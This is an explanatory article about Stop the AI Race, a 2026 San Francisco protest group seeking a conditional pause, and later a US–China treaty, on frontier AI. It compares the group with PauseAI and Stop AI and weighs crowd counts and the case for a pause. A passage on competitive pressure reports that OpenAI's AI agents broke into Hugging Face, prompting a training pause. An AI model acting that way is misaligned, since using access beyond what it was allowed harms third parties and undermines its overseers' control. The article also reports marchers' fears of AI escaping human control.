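# Stop the AI Race: the US protest movement to halt frontier AI development

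## What Stop the AI Race is and where it came from

Stop the AI Race is a US protest group that wants AI companies to stop building more powerful systems. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, founded it, and in 2026 it led marches on the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The group first asked the companies' chief executives to publicly promise that they would stop developing new models if every other major developer credibly did the same. By November 2026 it was asking the United States and China for a treaty against superintelligence. Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), a Greek report drawing on the news agency AFP, describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities.

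### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the companies on the marchers' routes, all develop such models. The AI race is the competition among companies like these, and between the United States and China, to build more capable AI first. Each competitor has a reason to keep going even if it would prefer that everyone stopped. Skai.gr reported Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, as saying at the time of the November protest that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the leaders of the American labs had come to much the same view by July. In game theory, a prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each party does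 better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

A pause means that AI companies stop training more capable frontier models but keep existing ones in use. OpenAI, for example, would keep running ChatGPT but would not train a stronger successor.

In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops while its rivals continue. *Stop AI now*, an online essay, describes how many people imagine an American pause: the frontier companies suddenly end their research and development, send their researchers on holiday and shut down their big training runs. The essay argues that China would not pull ahead at once, because the United States starts with a lead, so much depends on how fast China could close the gap.

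A conditional pause is a promise to pause if every other major developer credibly does the same. A company that makes this promise gives up nothing until its rivals stop too, so a set of such promises does not start a pause by itself. Every company can keep its word and go on building while it waits for the others. Somebody still has to set a date and confirm that everyone has stopped. The word "credibly" in the group's demand therefore depends on verification, the methods that parties to an agreement use to check that the others are keeping it.

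The idea that AI developers should stop together is older than the group. *Coordinated Pausing*, a policy paper from the period when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were new, proposed that whenever one frontier developer found sufficiently dangerous capabilities while testing a model, all of them would pause certain research and development. They would resume only after analysing the test results. Trazzi's version requires only that the other developers agree to stop, whether or not anyone has found a dangerous capability.

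Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. The worry is mostly about speed. *More than 1200 AI experts call for framework to manage pace* reports that Anthropic's published research suggests such a loop could eventually raise capabilities faster than society can put safeguards in place. The article concerns "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that AI company employees signed in the summer of 2026. The petition rests on the companies' belief that they are close to automating AI research. Its signatories want the means to slow down if they need to, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the petition does not call for a pause.

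### The 2023 letter and PauseAI

The campaign for a pause goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed, including Elon Musk, but no pause followed. You On AI Field Guide's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an entry in an online reference work, presents the letter's modest terms as deliberate, because a fixed period made it harder to dismiss the signatories as Luddites and a limit at the frontier left most AI research alone. The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped write the letter, came to see its failure as evidence that voluntary coordination among the labs was not enough. Stop the AI Race returned to voluntary coordination three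 years later, but asked each company to pause only if the others did.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, two months after the letter. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI, meaning the chance that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It protested at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, and outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February 2024. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the letter inspired the group's name and that the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder.

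PauseAI wants a global halt to frontier development until developers know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Its *Theory of Change* says that it doesn't expect any single company or country to pause, because whoever gets there first stands to gain too much money and power. It therefore favours an international treaty, and cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, as precedents. Its organisers also acknowledge that the pause is partly a rallying point. In a 2026 statement, PauseAI described its real project as an organised body of citizens who care about catastrophic risks and would support any serious safety policy, and said that such a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand".

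PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Its founder and director, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. Trazzi was familiar with the pause campaign before he led his own protest group. He interviewed Elmore for his podcast, The Inside View (*Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*), and they discussed whether a pause is possible past a certain threshold, what a protest should ask of OpenAI, and whether large crowds can stigmatise the companies' work.

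### The split over breaking the law

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI. Both favoured civil disobedience, which means openly and non-violently breaking the law in protest, such as by holding a sit-in that ends in arrest. PauseAI does not allow this, because its code of conduct requires members to obey the law as well as forbidding violence. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men started Stop AI in 2024, and a press release from Stop AI (2025) lists Derek Allen as a third co-founder.

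Stop AI wants a permanent and binding international ban on both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, not just a pause, according to Morgan (2026), who spent time with its members for the online magazine UnHerd. She defines AGI as AI that is as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Activists do not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence, and Stop AI used "AGI" in its press release to mean AI smarter than humans. The difference matters when comparing demands, because a ban on human-level AI would restrict development sooner than a ban on AI beyond that level. The group has blocked the entrances of office buildings and chained doors shut to press its case.

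Reichstadter and Kirchner, who met in PauseAI, are no longer in Stop AI. Morgan says Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while Stop AI has said it removed him. The group expelled Kirchner that November after he hit Matthew Hall, its newly elected leader, in an argument over its direction and money. By April 2026, Stop AI had five co-leaders, who said they were committed to non-violence in both actions and statements.

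### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter sat down on a folding chair near an entrance to Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began a hunger strike. A chalkboard beside him read "Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" He was 45, and in April 2022 he had gone without food for two weeks outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change. He was no longer part of Stop AI, so the strike was not an action of the group.

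A few days later Trazzi followed his example outside the London headquarters of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the two protests. Morgan writes that neither company responded. Reichstadter took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days before ending his strike.

He had demanded that Anthropic's managers, directors and employees stop at once, whatever anyone else did. When Trazzi protested in San Francisco the following March, he asked the companies for something they could agree to without falling behind.

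### A new group and its changing demand

Stop the AI Race was using that name by 21 March 2026, when it led a march past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi (2026) had explained the timing two days earlier in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, a series of forum posts. Anthropic had just removed a commitment to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules for building stronger models. Trazzi wanted the chief executives to say whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly did so. He saw these statements as a first step. Once everyone had agreed, he told the local television station KGO, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI" (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*).

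By July he was asking for a commitment instead of a statement, and he had added China to the parties that would have to stop. The request was narrow enough to win over at least one sceptic of protest marches, the writer Robin Sloan. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) explains that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but he admired the "elegance" of this demand and walked with the group from OpenAI to Anthropic.

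In September the group called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors, the city's legislature, to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier model development in the city. This was a departure for the group, since a city can bind only the companies within its limits and Trazzi's announcement did not make the pause conditional on what developers elsewhere did. He argued that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, had just asked for government intervention and that the federal government had not responded.

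The November demand went to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. It restored the principle that both sides stop together, but it also changed what they would stop. The promise Trazzi sought in the spring covered every new frontier model, while a treaty against superintelligence could allow new frontier models that fall short of it.

### How the three groups differ

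Stop the AI Race, PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse because they have similar names and march together. PauseAI had representatives in the coalition for the March protest, and members of Stop AI also joined. This confusion can do harm. After someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026, both PauseAI and Stop AI had to explain that the suspect had never been a member.

| Group | Founder | Demand | Tactics |
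|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race (by March 2026) | Michaël Trazzi | At first, a public promise from each major lab to pause if all the others credibly do; by November 2026, a US–China treaty banning superintelligence | Marches and rallies; Trazzi's announcements set no rule on lawbreaking |
| PauseAI (May 2023) | Joep Meindertsma | A global halt to frontier development until it is safe and under democratic control | Lawful protest and lobbying only |
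| Stop AI (2024) | Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, with Derek Allen | A permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence | Non-violent civil disobedience, such as blocking office doors |

### Staff, money and chapters

PauseAI began with volunteers working in their free time and became a registered non-profit foundation in February 2024. It says it spends donations on small grants for community projects, stipends for volunteers, local and national chapters, events and advertising, among other things. Its American counterpart, PauseAI US, is a tax-exempt charity with a small staff. It trains volunteers to lobby and reports 194 meetings with lawmakers so far and more than 5,000 calls and emails.

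Much less is clear about Stop the AI Race. Trazzi's announcements list speakers, partners and an expected turnout, but no employees, board, budget or legal form. Goldman identifies PauseAI's main funder and describes how Stop AI is led, but mentions Stop the AI Race only as the name of a protest. One trace of Trazzi's fundraising appears on Manifund, a site where people seek grants. Its page *Remmelt Ellen* lists Trazzi's project on how California became "ground zero" in the debate over who shapes AI, but the listing doesn't show who pays for the marches.

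The group looks more like the hub of a coalition than a membership organisation. In March it brought together Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI; David Krueger of the campaign group Evitable; the Berkeley professor Will Fithian; and people from PauseAI, QuitGPT and Humans First. In July Trazzi counted 13 groups. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race as one of 18 partners in the 20 October walkout, along with much larger organisations such as National Nurses United and the Women's March.

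It is unclear whether Stop the AI Race has chapters. The marches Trazzi called for in March, July and September were all planned for San Francisco. For 14 November, organisers planned simultaneous marches in San Francisco, New York, Washington and Paris. This could mean that it has branches in each city, but at least in France it seems to have relied on an existing group, Pause IA, to bring people out. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, a listing for French activists, names both groups as co-organisers, and Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, attributes the call to Pause IA.

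## The protests of 2026 and whether the movement is growing

Stop the AI Race held at least four protests in San Francisco in 2026, on 21 March, 11 July, 17 September and 14 November. The smallest drew about two dozen people and the largest, by one reporter's count, drew "hundreds". In the same months other groups protested against OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, New York, Washington and Bellevue, a city near Seattle. Only the protests that Stop the AI Race ran itself show how many people it can bring out, but all of these protests are easily mistaken for a single campaign because activists often attend one another's events.

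### The March march

The group's first march was on Saturday 21 March. On its event page, Stop The AI Race (2026) announced a peaceful four-hour march with speeches at three AI companies' offices. It would start at noon outside Anthropic on Howard Street, go south to OpenAI in Mission Bay and west to xAI in the Mission District, and end with a celebration in Dolores Park. The organisers also called the September 2025 protest at Google DeepMind "our" protest, so the group seems to regard Trazzi's hunger strike in London as part of its history.

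Will Fithian, the Berkeley statistics professor, came straight from his son's birthday party and talked about the prospect of his children not having a future. Another speaker, writing in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, thought Fithian's speech was the best of the afternoon. Few people were on the streets that Saturday, but some honked and cheered.

Published counts of the crowd vary by a factor of two or more. Pathak (2026), in *Stop the AI Race*, a report from New Delhi, wrote of "dozens" of protesters. The speaker's account implies about 150, made up of fifty or so who went on to celebrate in the park and another hundred or so. exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) and Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) both give "nearly 200". Participants rarely give a lower figure than the press, which makes the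 speaker's figure more believable.

The event page on Luma lists 189 people as having gone, but this figure counts registrations, and some of those people may not have attended. Others may have attended without appearing on the list, since the organisers also took anonymous registrations on a second site, Partiful. The "nearly 200" in the press may be the same number rounded up. A crowd of between 150 and 200 fits all the evidence except the description "dozens", which suggests a smaller crowd.

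The speaker called this the largest protest specifically about "AI safety", but said there had probably been larger ones against AI or data centres for other reasons. Earlier protests on the subject were small. For example, seven people are listed as having attended PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty*, which went from the Capitol to the State Department.

The speaker thought most of those who marched in March believed that AI is quite likely to escape human control and kill everyone. People with this view had mostly stayed away from PauseAI's protests. The speaker was unsure why they came this time, but guessed that the timing and the branding helped. Members of PauseAI and QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI, also marched, as did academics and former employees of AI labs.

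### The July march

Stop The AI Race (2026) announced a second march, writing, "We're going bigger this time!" The organisers first set it for 27 June and said the route might depend on the size of the crowd. They hoped it would be the biggest march to end the AI race so far.

The march took place on Saturday 11 July. Hunter (2026) photographed it for the local news site Mission Local in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*. The protesters met outside OpenAI, crossed the Fourth Street Bridge to Anthropic and went on to Google DeepMind, which had not been on the route in March. Outside OpenAI, two people held a banner reading "AI is not inevitable", and others stretched an orange PauseAI banner below the bridge that joins the company's buildings.

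Before the march, its supporters tried to recruit people who work in the industry. *You should come to the AI protest*, an online appeal, addresses the worry that employees of frontier companies would seem to be protesting against their own employers. It answers that the companies have hinted at stopping the race without committing to it, so employees who march are supporting a goal their employers share. It also argues that enough people are already trying to change the companies from inside. There is no count of how many employees took this advice, but if many did, the march drew on a group that earlier protests had hardly reached.

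Hunter, who was there, put the crowd at the July march at "hundreds", while other coverage put it at "more than 100". Both can be true, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the protests grew after March. The July march was somewhat larger than the first if "hundreds" means at least 200, but smaller if the crowd was only a little over 100. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was reached, and photographs taken along a route show only part of a moving crowd. Hunter's pictures do show dozens of people with signs outside OpenAI alone.

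### Washington and Bellevue in August

The largest group of arrests came at a protest organised by the climate group Sunrise Movement with QuitGPT, not by Stop the AI Race. On Monday 10 August, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, where OpenAI has a public-facing lobbying office. Common Dreams (2026) calls the office "The Workshop" and places it a few blocks from the White House.

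The students unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs such as "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours, police entered the lobby and arrested 13 of them. This figure is among the better documented of the year because Wilkins (2026) obtained the police incident report for *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. The report lists the charge as unlawful entry and shows that officers took seven of the protesters to one station, four to another and two to a third.

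Raya Gupta, a student organiser, said that her friends had chosen to risk arrest. She gave her reasons as jobs after college, clean drinking water and the political power of large technology companies. The occupation was one of a series of actions in more than 20 states that month, under the slogan "Dump Big Tech".

Four days later the same campaign reached OpenAI's office in Bellevue. In *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, a report for the technology site GeekWire, Bishop (2026) describes demonstrators in hot pink vests marked "AI agent" who walked into the lobby with balloons and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". Bishop says the protest drew national attention. That attention is poor evidence of the movement's size, since costumes and balloons can make even a small protest newsworthy.

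### September and October in San Francisco

On Thursday 17 September, protesters gathered outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, on its last day. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, local television reporter Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen. This is the lowest figure for any of the group's own protests in 2026, but this one was on a weekday morning and the other three were on Saturdays.

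OpenAI held its own conference in the city on 29 September. Dozens of activists protested outside, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian digest of a report by the news agency LaPresse. They wanted the company to cut its ties with the Trump administration. This demand differs from a pause because OpenAI could meet it without slowing its research.

The walkout of Tuesday 20 October took place in far more locations. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched in August. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, including Los Angeles and New York. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco, with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

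Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led that rally. Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, was one of the speakers, and Irreplaceable listed Stop the AI Race as a partner. These links are not enough to credit Stop the AI Race with the other rallies or to blame it for the small crowd.

### The treaty marches and the day Anthropic went public

On Saturday 14 November, Stop the AI Race returned to OpenAI's headquarters, this time to call for a treaty between the United States and China. AFP reported from the protest, and Skai.gr put the crowd at about 150. The protesters chanted that they didn't want a robot war, and one sign read "AI is a weapon of mass destruction!" Trazzi told them he feared that American and Chinese companies would soon build an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone present.

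The organisers had planned marches in New York, Washington and Paris for the same day. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant announced a two-hour march in Paris from the American embassy along the Seine to the Chinese embassy, finishing at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It said a large turnout was very important and asked readers to register and share the link. The listing went up before the march, so it is evidence of the organisers' plans but not of the turnout.

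Five days later, on 19 November, Anthropic's shares began trading. Several hundred people protested in San Francisco that day, and police arrested four. By that count, the protest was at least as large as any that Stop the AI Race held during the year. It is unclear who organised it. The date does not identify the organiser, because other groups had been campaigning separately against the share sale, including in New York ten days earlier.

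### New York

Groups other than Stop the AI Race organised most of the recorded protests in New York. The earliest was a block party on Friday 15 May in Sara D. Roosevelt Park, on the Lower East Side. *Closed AI* (2026), the invitation from QuitGPT, Luddites of NYC and SunriseNYC, offered food, music, art-making and help in "switching off of big tech". The organisers objected mainly to OpenAI's political spending, including money they said it was using to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in the city. The source is an invitation, so it doesn't show how many people came.

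New York was also one of the cities in Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October. KQED's count of two dozen is for San Francisco alone. Multiplying it by 50 would not give a reliable national total, because a rally on a large campus might have been many times bigger and one in a small town might have drawn only a few people.

The best documented New York protest is the occupation of Anthropic's lobby on Monday 9 November. Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit occupied it to oppose AI billionaires and Anthropic's coming IPO. Pak photographed the whole event for *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (2026). About a dozen protesters went into the lobby and another dozen or two stayed outside. Perhaps two dozen police officers arrived after about 15 minutes, and for a while they outnumbered the protesters in the lobby.

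An officer with a megaphone told the protesters to leave or face arrest. Five stayed and sat down behind a banner reading "Block the IPO". Pak saw a few people, probably Anthropic employees, push past the protesters angrily, while others by the lifts smiled and took pictures.

Stop the AI Race had no known part in the occupation. Its own connection with New York is the treaty march planned for the following Saturday. As with Paris, there is an announcement but no crowd count.

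### The counts side by side

| Date (2026) | Place | Organiser | Crowd, and who counted | Arrests | Part played by Stop the AI Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | "Dozens" (Pathak); about 150 (a speaker); "nearly 200" (exchange4media, Tech Newsday) | None known | Ran it |
| 15 May | New York | QuitGPT, Luddites of NYC, SunriseNYC | No count | None known | None known |
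| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | "Hundreds" (Hunter); "more than 100" (other coverage) | None known | Ran it |
| 10 August | Washington | Sunrise Movement, QuitGPT | Over 30 (Wilkins) | 13 | None known |
| 14 August | Bellevue | "Dump Big Tech" campaign | No count | None known | None known |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen (Torrez) | None known | Ran it |
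| 29 September | San Francisco | Unclear | "Dozens" (Zazoom) | None known | None known |
| 20 October | San Francisco | Irreplaceable | About two dozen (KQED) | None known | Partner; supplied a speaker |
| 20 October | New York | Irreplaceable | No count | None known | Partner |
| 9 November | New York | Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change, Planet Over Profit | About a dozen inside, one or two dozen outside (Pak) | 5 | None known |
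| 14 November | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150 (AFP, in Skai.gr) | None known | Ran it |
| 14 November | Paris | Stop the AI Race, Pause IA | No count | None known | Co-organised |
| 14 November | New York, Washington | Part of the same call as San Francisco and Paris | No count | None known | Part of its treaty campaign |
| 19 November | San Francisco | Unclear | Several hundred | 4 | Unclear |

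At least 18 of the 22 arrests in the table came at protests that other groups ran. The remaining four were on 19 November.

### Whether the movement is growing

Stop the AI Race planned marches in more cities in November than in March, but its crowds in San Francisco had not clearly grown. The best comparison is between its three Saturday protests there, which drew roughly 150 to 200 people in March, somewhere between 100 and a few hundred in July, and about 150 in November. Crowd estimates like these can easily be wrong by a third in either direction, so attendance may have grown or fallen a little since March, but it probably did not double.

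Including the September rally would make the record look worse, somewhat unfairly, because it was held on a Thursday morning, when many people who would march on a Saturday are at work. The November crowd might also have been larger if the organisers had not called marches elsewhere on the same day. The effect was probably small, because people in Sacramento would still have come to San Francisco and few would have travelled there from Paris.

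The protest of 19 November matters more to whether the movement is growing, but what it shows depends on who organised it, which is not known. If Stop the AI Race did, then the group brought out several hundred people on a Thursday, five days after bringing out 150 on a Saturday, and it would be fair to say that its crowds were growing. If the groups opposed to the share sale did, then they could bring out more people than Stop the AI Race could.

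#### More cities

The increase in cities is the best evidence that the movement is growing. The group marched in one city in March and in July, and planned marches in four for November. But Pause IA, an existing group, helped organize the Paris march. Crowd counts from Paris, New York and Washington would show how many people the new cities added. If 20 people had marched in each, they would have added 60 to the total, less than half the San Francisco turnout.

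The wider opposition to AI companies reached many more places, through the "Dump Big Tech" actions in August and Irreplaceable's walkout in October. Protesters even appeared at a gathering of technology executives in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, linked to the G20 group of large economies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*, took their presence as a sign of the industry's growing unpopularity.

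These events suggest that more people were prepared to protest about AI, or at least that more organisations were prepared to arrange protests. They are weaker evidence of support for stopping frontier development. Wilkins describes AI as an "omni-cause", an issue to which Americans of all political views attach their other worries. A writer for the technology newsletter Platformer had noticed the same mixture at a protest over OpenAI's military work. In *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, the writer recalls not knowing whether to expect Luddites, hippies worried about water or technocrats loyal to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. People posting online about quitting ChatGPT had complained of everything from data privacy to Trump.

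#### More allies

Trazzi counted 13 groups behind the July march, which he had assembled himself. The October walkout had 18 partners, but Irreplaceable compiled that list, and Stop the AI Race was one of the names on it. The higher number therefore doesn't by itself show growth.

Partner organisations also add fewer people to a crowd than their number suggests. The October rally in San Francisco had 18 partners but drew about two dozen people, fewer than two for each partner. Some of those partners work mainly in other parts of the country and would have had no reason to send anyone to OpenAI's office. An organisation can also lend its name without asking its members to attend.

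A longer list can put the group's speakers in front of people who have never been to one of its marches, as Blair's speech in October did. His listeners had come to demand that Congress regulate AI, whereas the group wants the most powerful systems stopped.

The groups overlap, so adding up the supporters of every group in the table would count some people several times. QuitGPT's members, for example, marched with Stop the AI Race in March, and QuitGPT then helped organise the New York block party in May and the Washington occupation in August.

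#### Sign-ups

Sign-ups would be the easiest way to follow the group's growth, because a website counts them the same way each time. But the only figure for one of its own marches is the 189 registrations for March, and one figure can't show a trend. PauseAI's earlier treaty march in Washington had seven registrations, but the two are hard to compare because a different group held that march, in another city and with different speakers.

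Sign-ups for other campaigns could also be mistaken for sign-ups for Stop the AI Race. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence* recruits for a march in Washington to support an international ban on superintelligence. The organizers take their name from a book that many of the protesters in March would have agreed with, and their cause is close to what Trazzi was asking for by November. But people who sign up have promised to go to a different event, and may never have heard of Trazzi.

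#### Friends, and friends of friends

Legal Insurrection, a conservative American website, published a much less flattering account of the protests in September. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, puts the word "protests" in quotation marks when introducing events in San Francisco, Bellevue and Poland. The charge has some truth if "manufactured" means that organisers planned the events and supplied the props, as the demonstrators' matching pink vests indicate. But most demonstrations are planned this way, and the planning doesn't show that the demonstrators were insincere.

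The March speaker's account suggests a different weakness: although organisers had put up posters and handed out flyers, virtually everyone who came seemed to know someone else who was going. The speaker compared it to getting people to see your band at the local bar. One reader replied that the speaker's name on the programme had been a reason to turn up.

Organisers can fill a first march quickly by asking their friends, but the crowd won't grow if only the same people return. The speaker hoped the next march would reach "friends of friends of friends", and wanted eventually to bring out the millions of Americans who think AI is moving too fast. Hundreds of people were sitting in Dolores Park that afternoon, far more than had marched. Eight months later, about as many people stood outside OpenAI as the speaker had counted in March.

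## The organisers' case for a pause that binds everyone

Between March and November, Stop the AI Race went from asking companies for promises to asking for a treaty, but its reasoning changed much less. Trazzi believes that AI able to improve itself could kill everyone and that competition keeps each developer going anyway. He wants an arrangement in which nobody has to stop alone.

### How the demand changed

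The organisers' single demand at the March protest was that "every CEO must publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development" on condition that "every other lab does the same", according to the event page quoted by SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site.

Trazzi had made a wider appeal six months earlier. *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, his statement from outside the company's office, called on its management, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race. The organisers later described a conditional pause as that protest's main request, and thought they had partly won it. According to Stop The AI Race, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to one. Amodei said there that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. The organisers also pointed to OpenAI's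 charter, which commits the company to stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI. In March, they asked chief executives to formally state a position that some had already expressed loosely.

For the July march, Trazzi asked each chief executive to commit to ending work on stronger models if China and the other major companies did the same. People could keep using existing models. In his March announcement he had asked only for statements, although the event page already used the word "commit". The difference mattered more by July because Anthropic had since made a statement. In a passage that Sloan quotes, the company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. Trazzi objected that expecting to do something isn't committing to it. A company that only expects to pause can change its mind without breaking its word,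 and Anthropic had dropped a firmer pledge that February.

In September, because the federal government had not answered the companies' appeals, the group moved from seeking promises to asking San Francisco to enforce a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend.

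Trazzi had a treaty in mind before the July march, so the treaty demand of November was a smaller change than it appears. In a comment under *AI pause*, an essay by Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, he set out how protesting could lead to "an AI Pause / International Treaty". Protests would bring in organisations that already campaign on other issues, attract press coverage and lead journalists to ask chief executives about a pause. The companies would then make stronger conditional statements. These promises were a step towards an agreement between governments, which the group asked for directly in November. It probably chose that time because Trump and Xi were due to meet at a summit five days after the march.

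### The danger

Trazzi told local reporters in March that "building AI that can automate AI research, and that can self improve" could cause human extinction, according to Futurism. He added that the labs' chief executives, like him and other researchers, say the risk is real.

Citing the chief executives makes it harder for their companies to dismiss the marchers as cranks, but their statements are weaker as evidence of danger. A reader of *An easy coordination problem*, another essay by Grace, suggested that investors who hear a founder describe a product as world-destroying conclude only that it is powerful. If so, a chief executive can gain from talking about extinction. Warnings that come with a request to slow down are harder to explain this way. Leo Gao, of OpenAI's technical staff, signed the summer petition on pacing AI and compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain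 reaction", Axios reports.

The case for a pause rests on more than the risk of extinction. *You should come to the AI protest* lists other reasons for the July march, including the risk that human labour will lose all its value and that power will be concentrated in a few hands. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone may still think one of these likely enough to justify stopping. But these lesser dangers also justify less drastic measures. A government might respond to mass unemployment with taxes and benefits, for example, and let development continue.

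### The pressure to keep going

The organisers say competition keeps the companies from stopping, even if the danger is great. The companies' own employees who signed the petition agree, writing that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios adds a financial reason: about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so many people besides the companies' owners would lose money in a slowdown.

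Despite this pressure, a company can pause briefly for its own reasons. OpenAI paused its model training in the summer after its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But companies say they cannot pause for long enough to let a rival overtake them.

Grace doubts that coordinating a pause is as hard as people say. In *An easy coordination problem* she points out that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all describe AI as a huge danger, and asks what would stop them from agreeing on a mutual pause if they decided they wanted one. They would also need China's leader, but she asks whether he is really beyond reason or incentives.

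One reader replied that most of these men have "borrowed" power. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may keep their positions only as long as AI progresses, and even Musk depends on investors who expect growth. Trazzi raised a similar problem in a forum comment, asking whether investors wouldn't replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. As he understood it, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats, so investors could not remove Amodei directly, but a large enough majority of shareholders might change the trust's rules first. If chief executives are this constrained, winning them over is not enough, which is an argument for asking for their promises in public, where boards and investors also hear the request.

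### Why a conditional promise should cost little

A conditional promise to pause binds a company only if the others pause too. A company that believes its rivals will never agree therefore loses nothing by signing, and one that hopes they will agree has good reason to sign. Refusing is harder to explain, because it suggests that the company would keep racing even if it didn't have to.

This depends on how the promise is worded. Companies that promise to pause only once the others *have paused* can all keep waiting for each other. To avoid this, a reader of *You should come to the AI protest* proposed a "self-ratifying commitment", in which each lab would promise to stop developing more powerful AI once every major lab had *made the same promise*. The pause would start when the last lab signed, so no lab would have to pause before the others.

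The self-ratifying version is also a bigger commitment. A company that signs it can no longer choose when to stop, because the pause begins when the last rival signs. It also risks another signatory continuing to train in secret. SFist complained that the organisers didn't explain what they wanted to accomplish during a pause, and added that getting every Chinese company to agree "seems impossible".

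Other supporters of a pause want more detail too. One reader of *AI pause* asked whether a pause would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, close new data centres or forbid higher scores on a coding test. The same reader worried that a real pause might contain an exception giving the National Security Agency the most advanced AI. Another wanted to know in advance what would end the pause. Without such detail, a chief executive could promise to "pause frontier development" and later argue that the company's next model didn't count.

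### How one demand won over a sceptic

One advantage of the vagueness is that people who disagree about AI can ask for the same thing. Sloan, the writer, had used and thought about the technology for ten years. He joined the July march because it had one clear demand that "could conceivably be met", a combination he thought rare in a protest movement.

His reasons for wanting a pause are also more modest than Trazzi's. He writes that AI is powerful, that nobody really understands how it works, and that its effects on the economy and on people's minds are so large that they are hard to plan around. He thinks this calls for caution on the scale of "countries and years" rather than weeks. He does not want to outlaw language models, and he expects businesses and researchers to need decades to absorb the ones they already have. Even if AI turns out to be less deadly than the most worried marchers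 believe, he would like humanity to show that it can choose how to develop a technology. If it can't, he says, the market is already a machine god that rules the planet.

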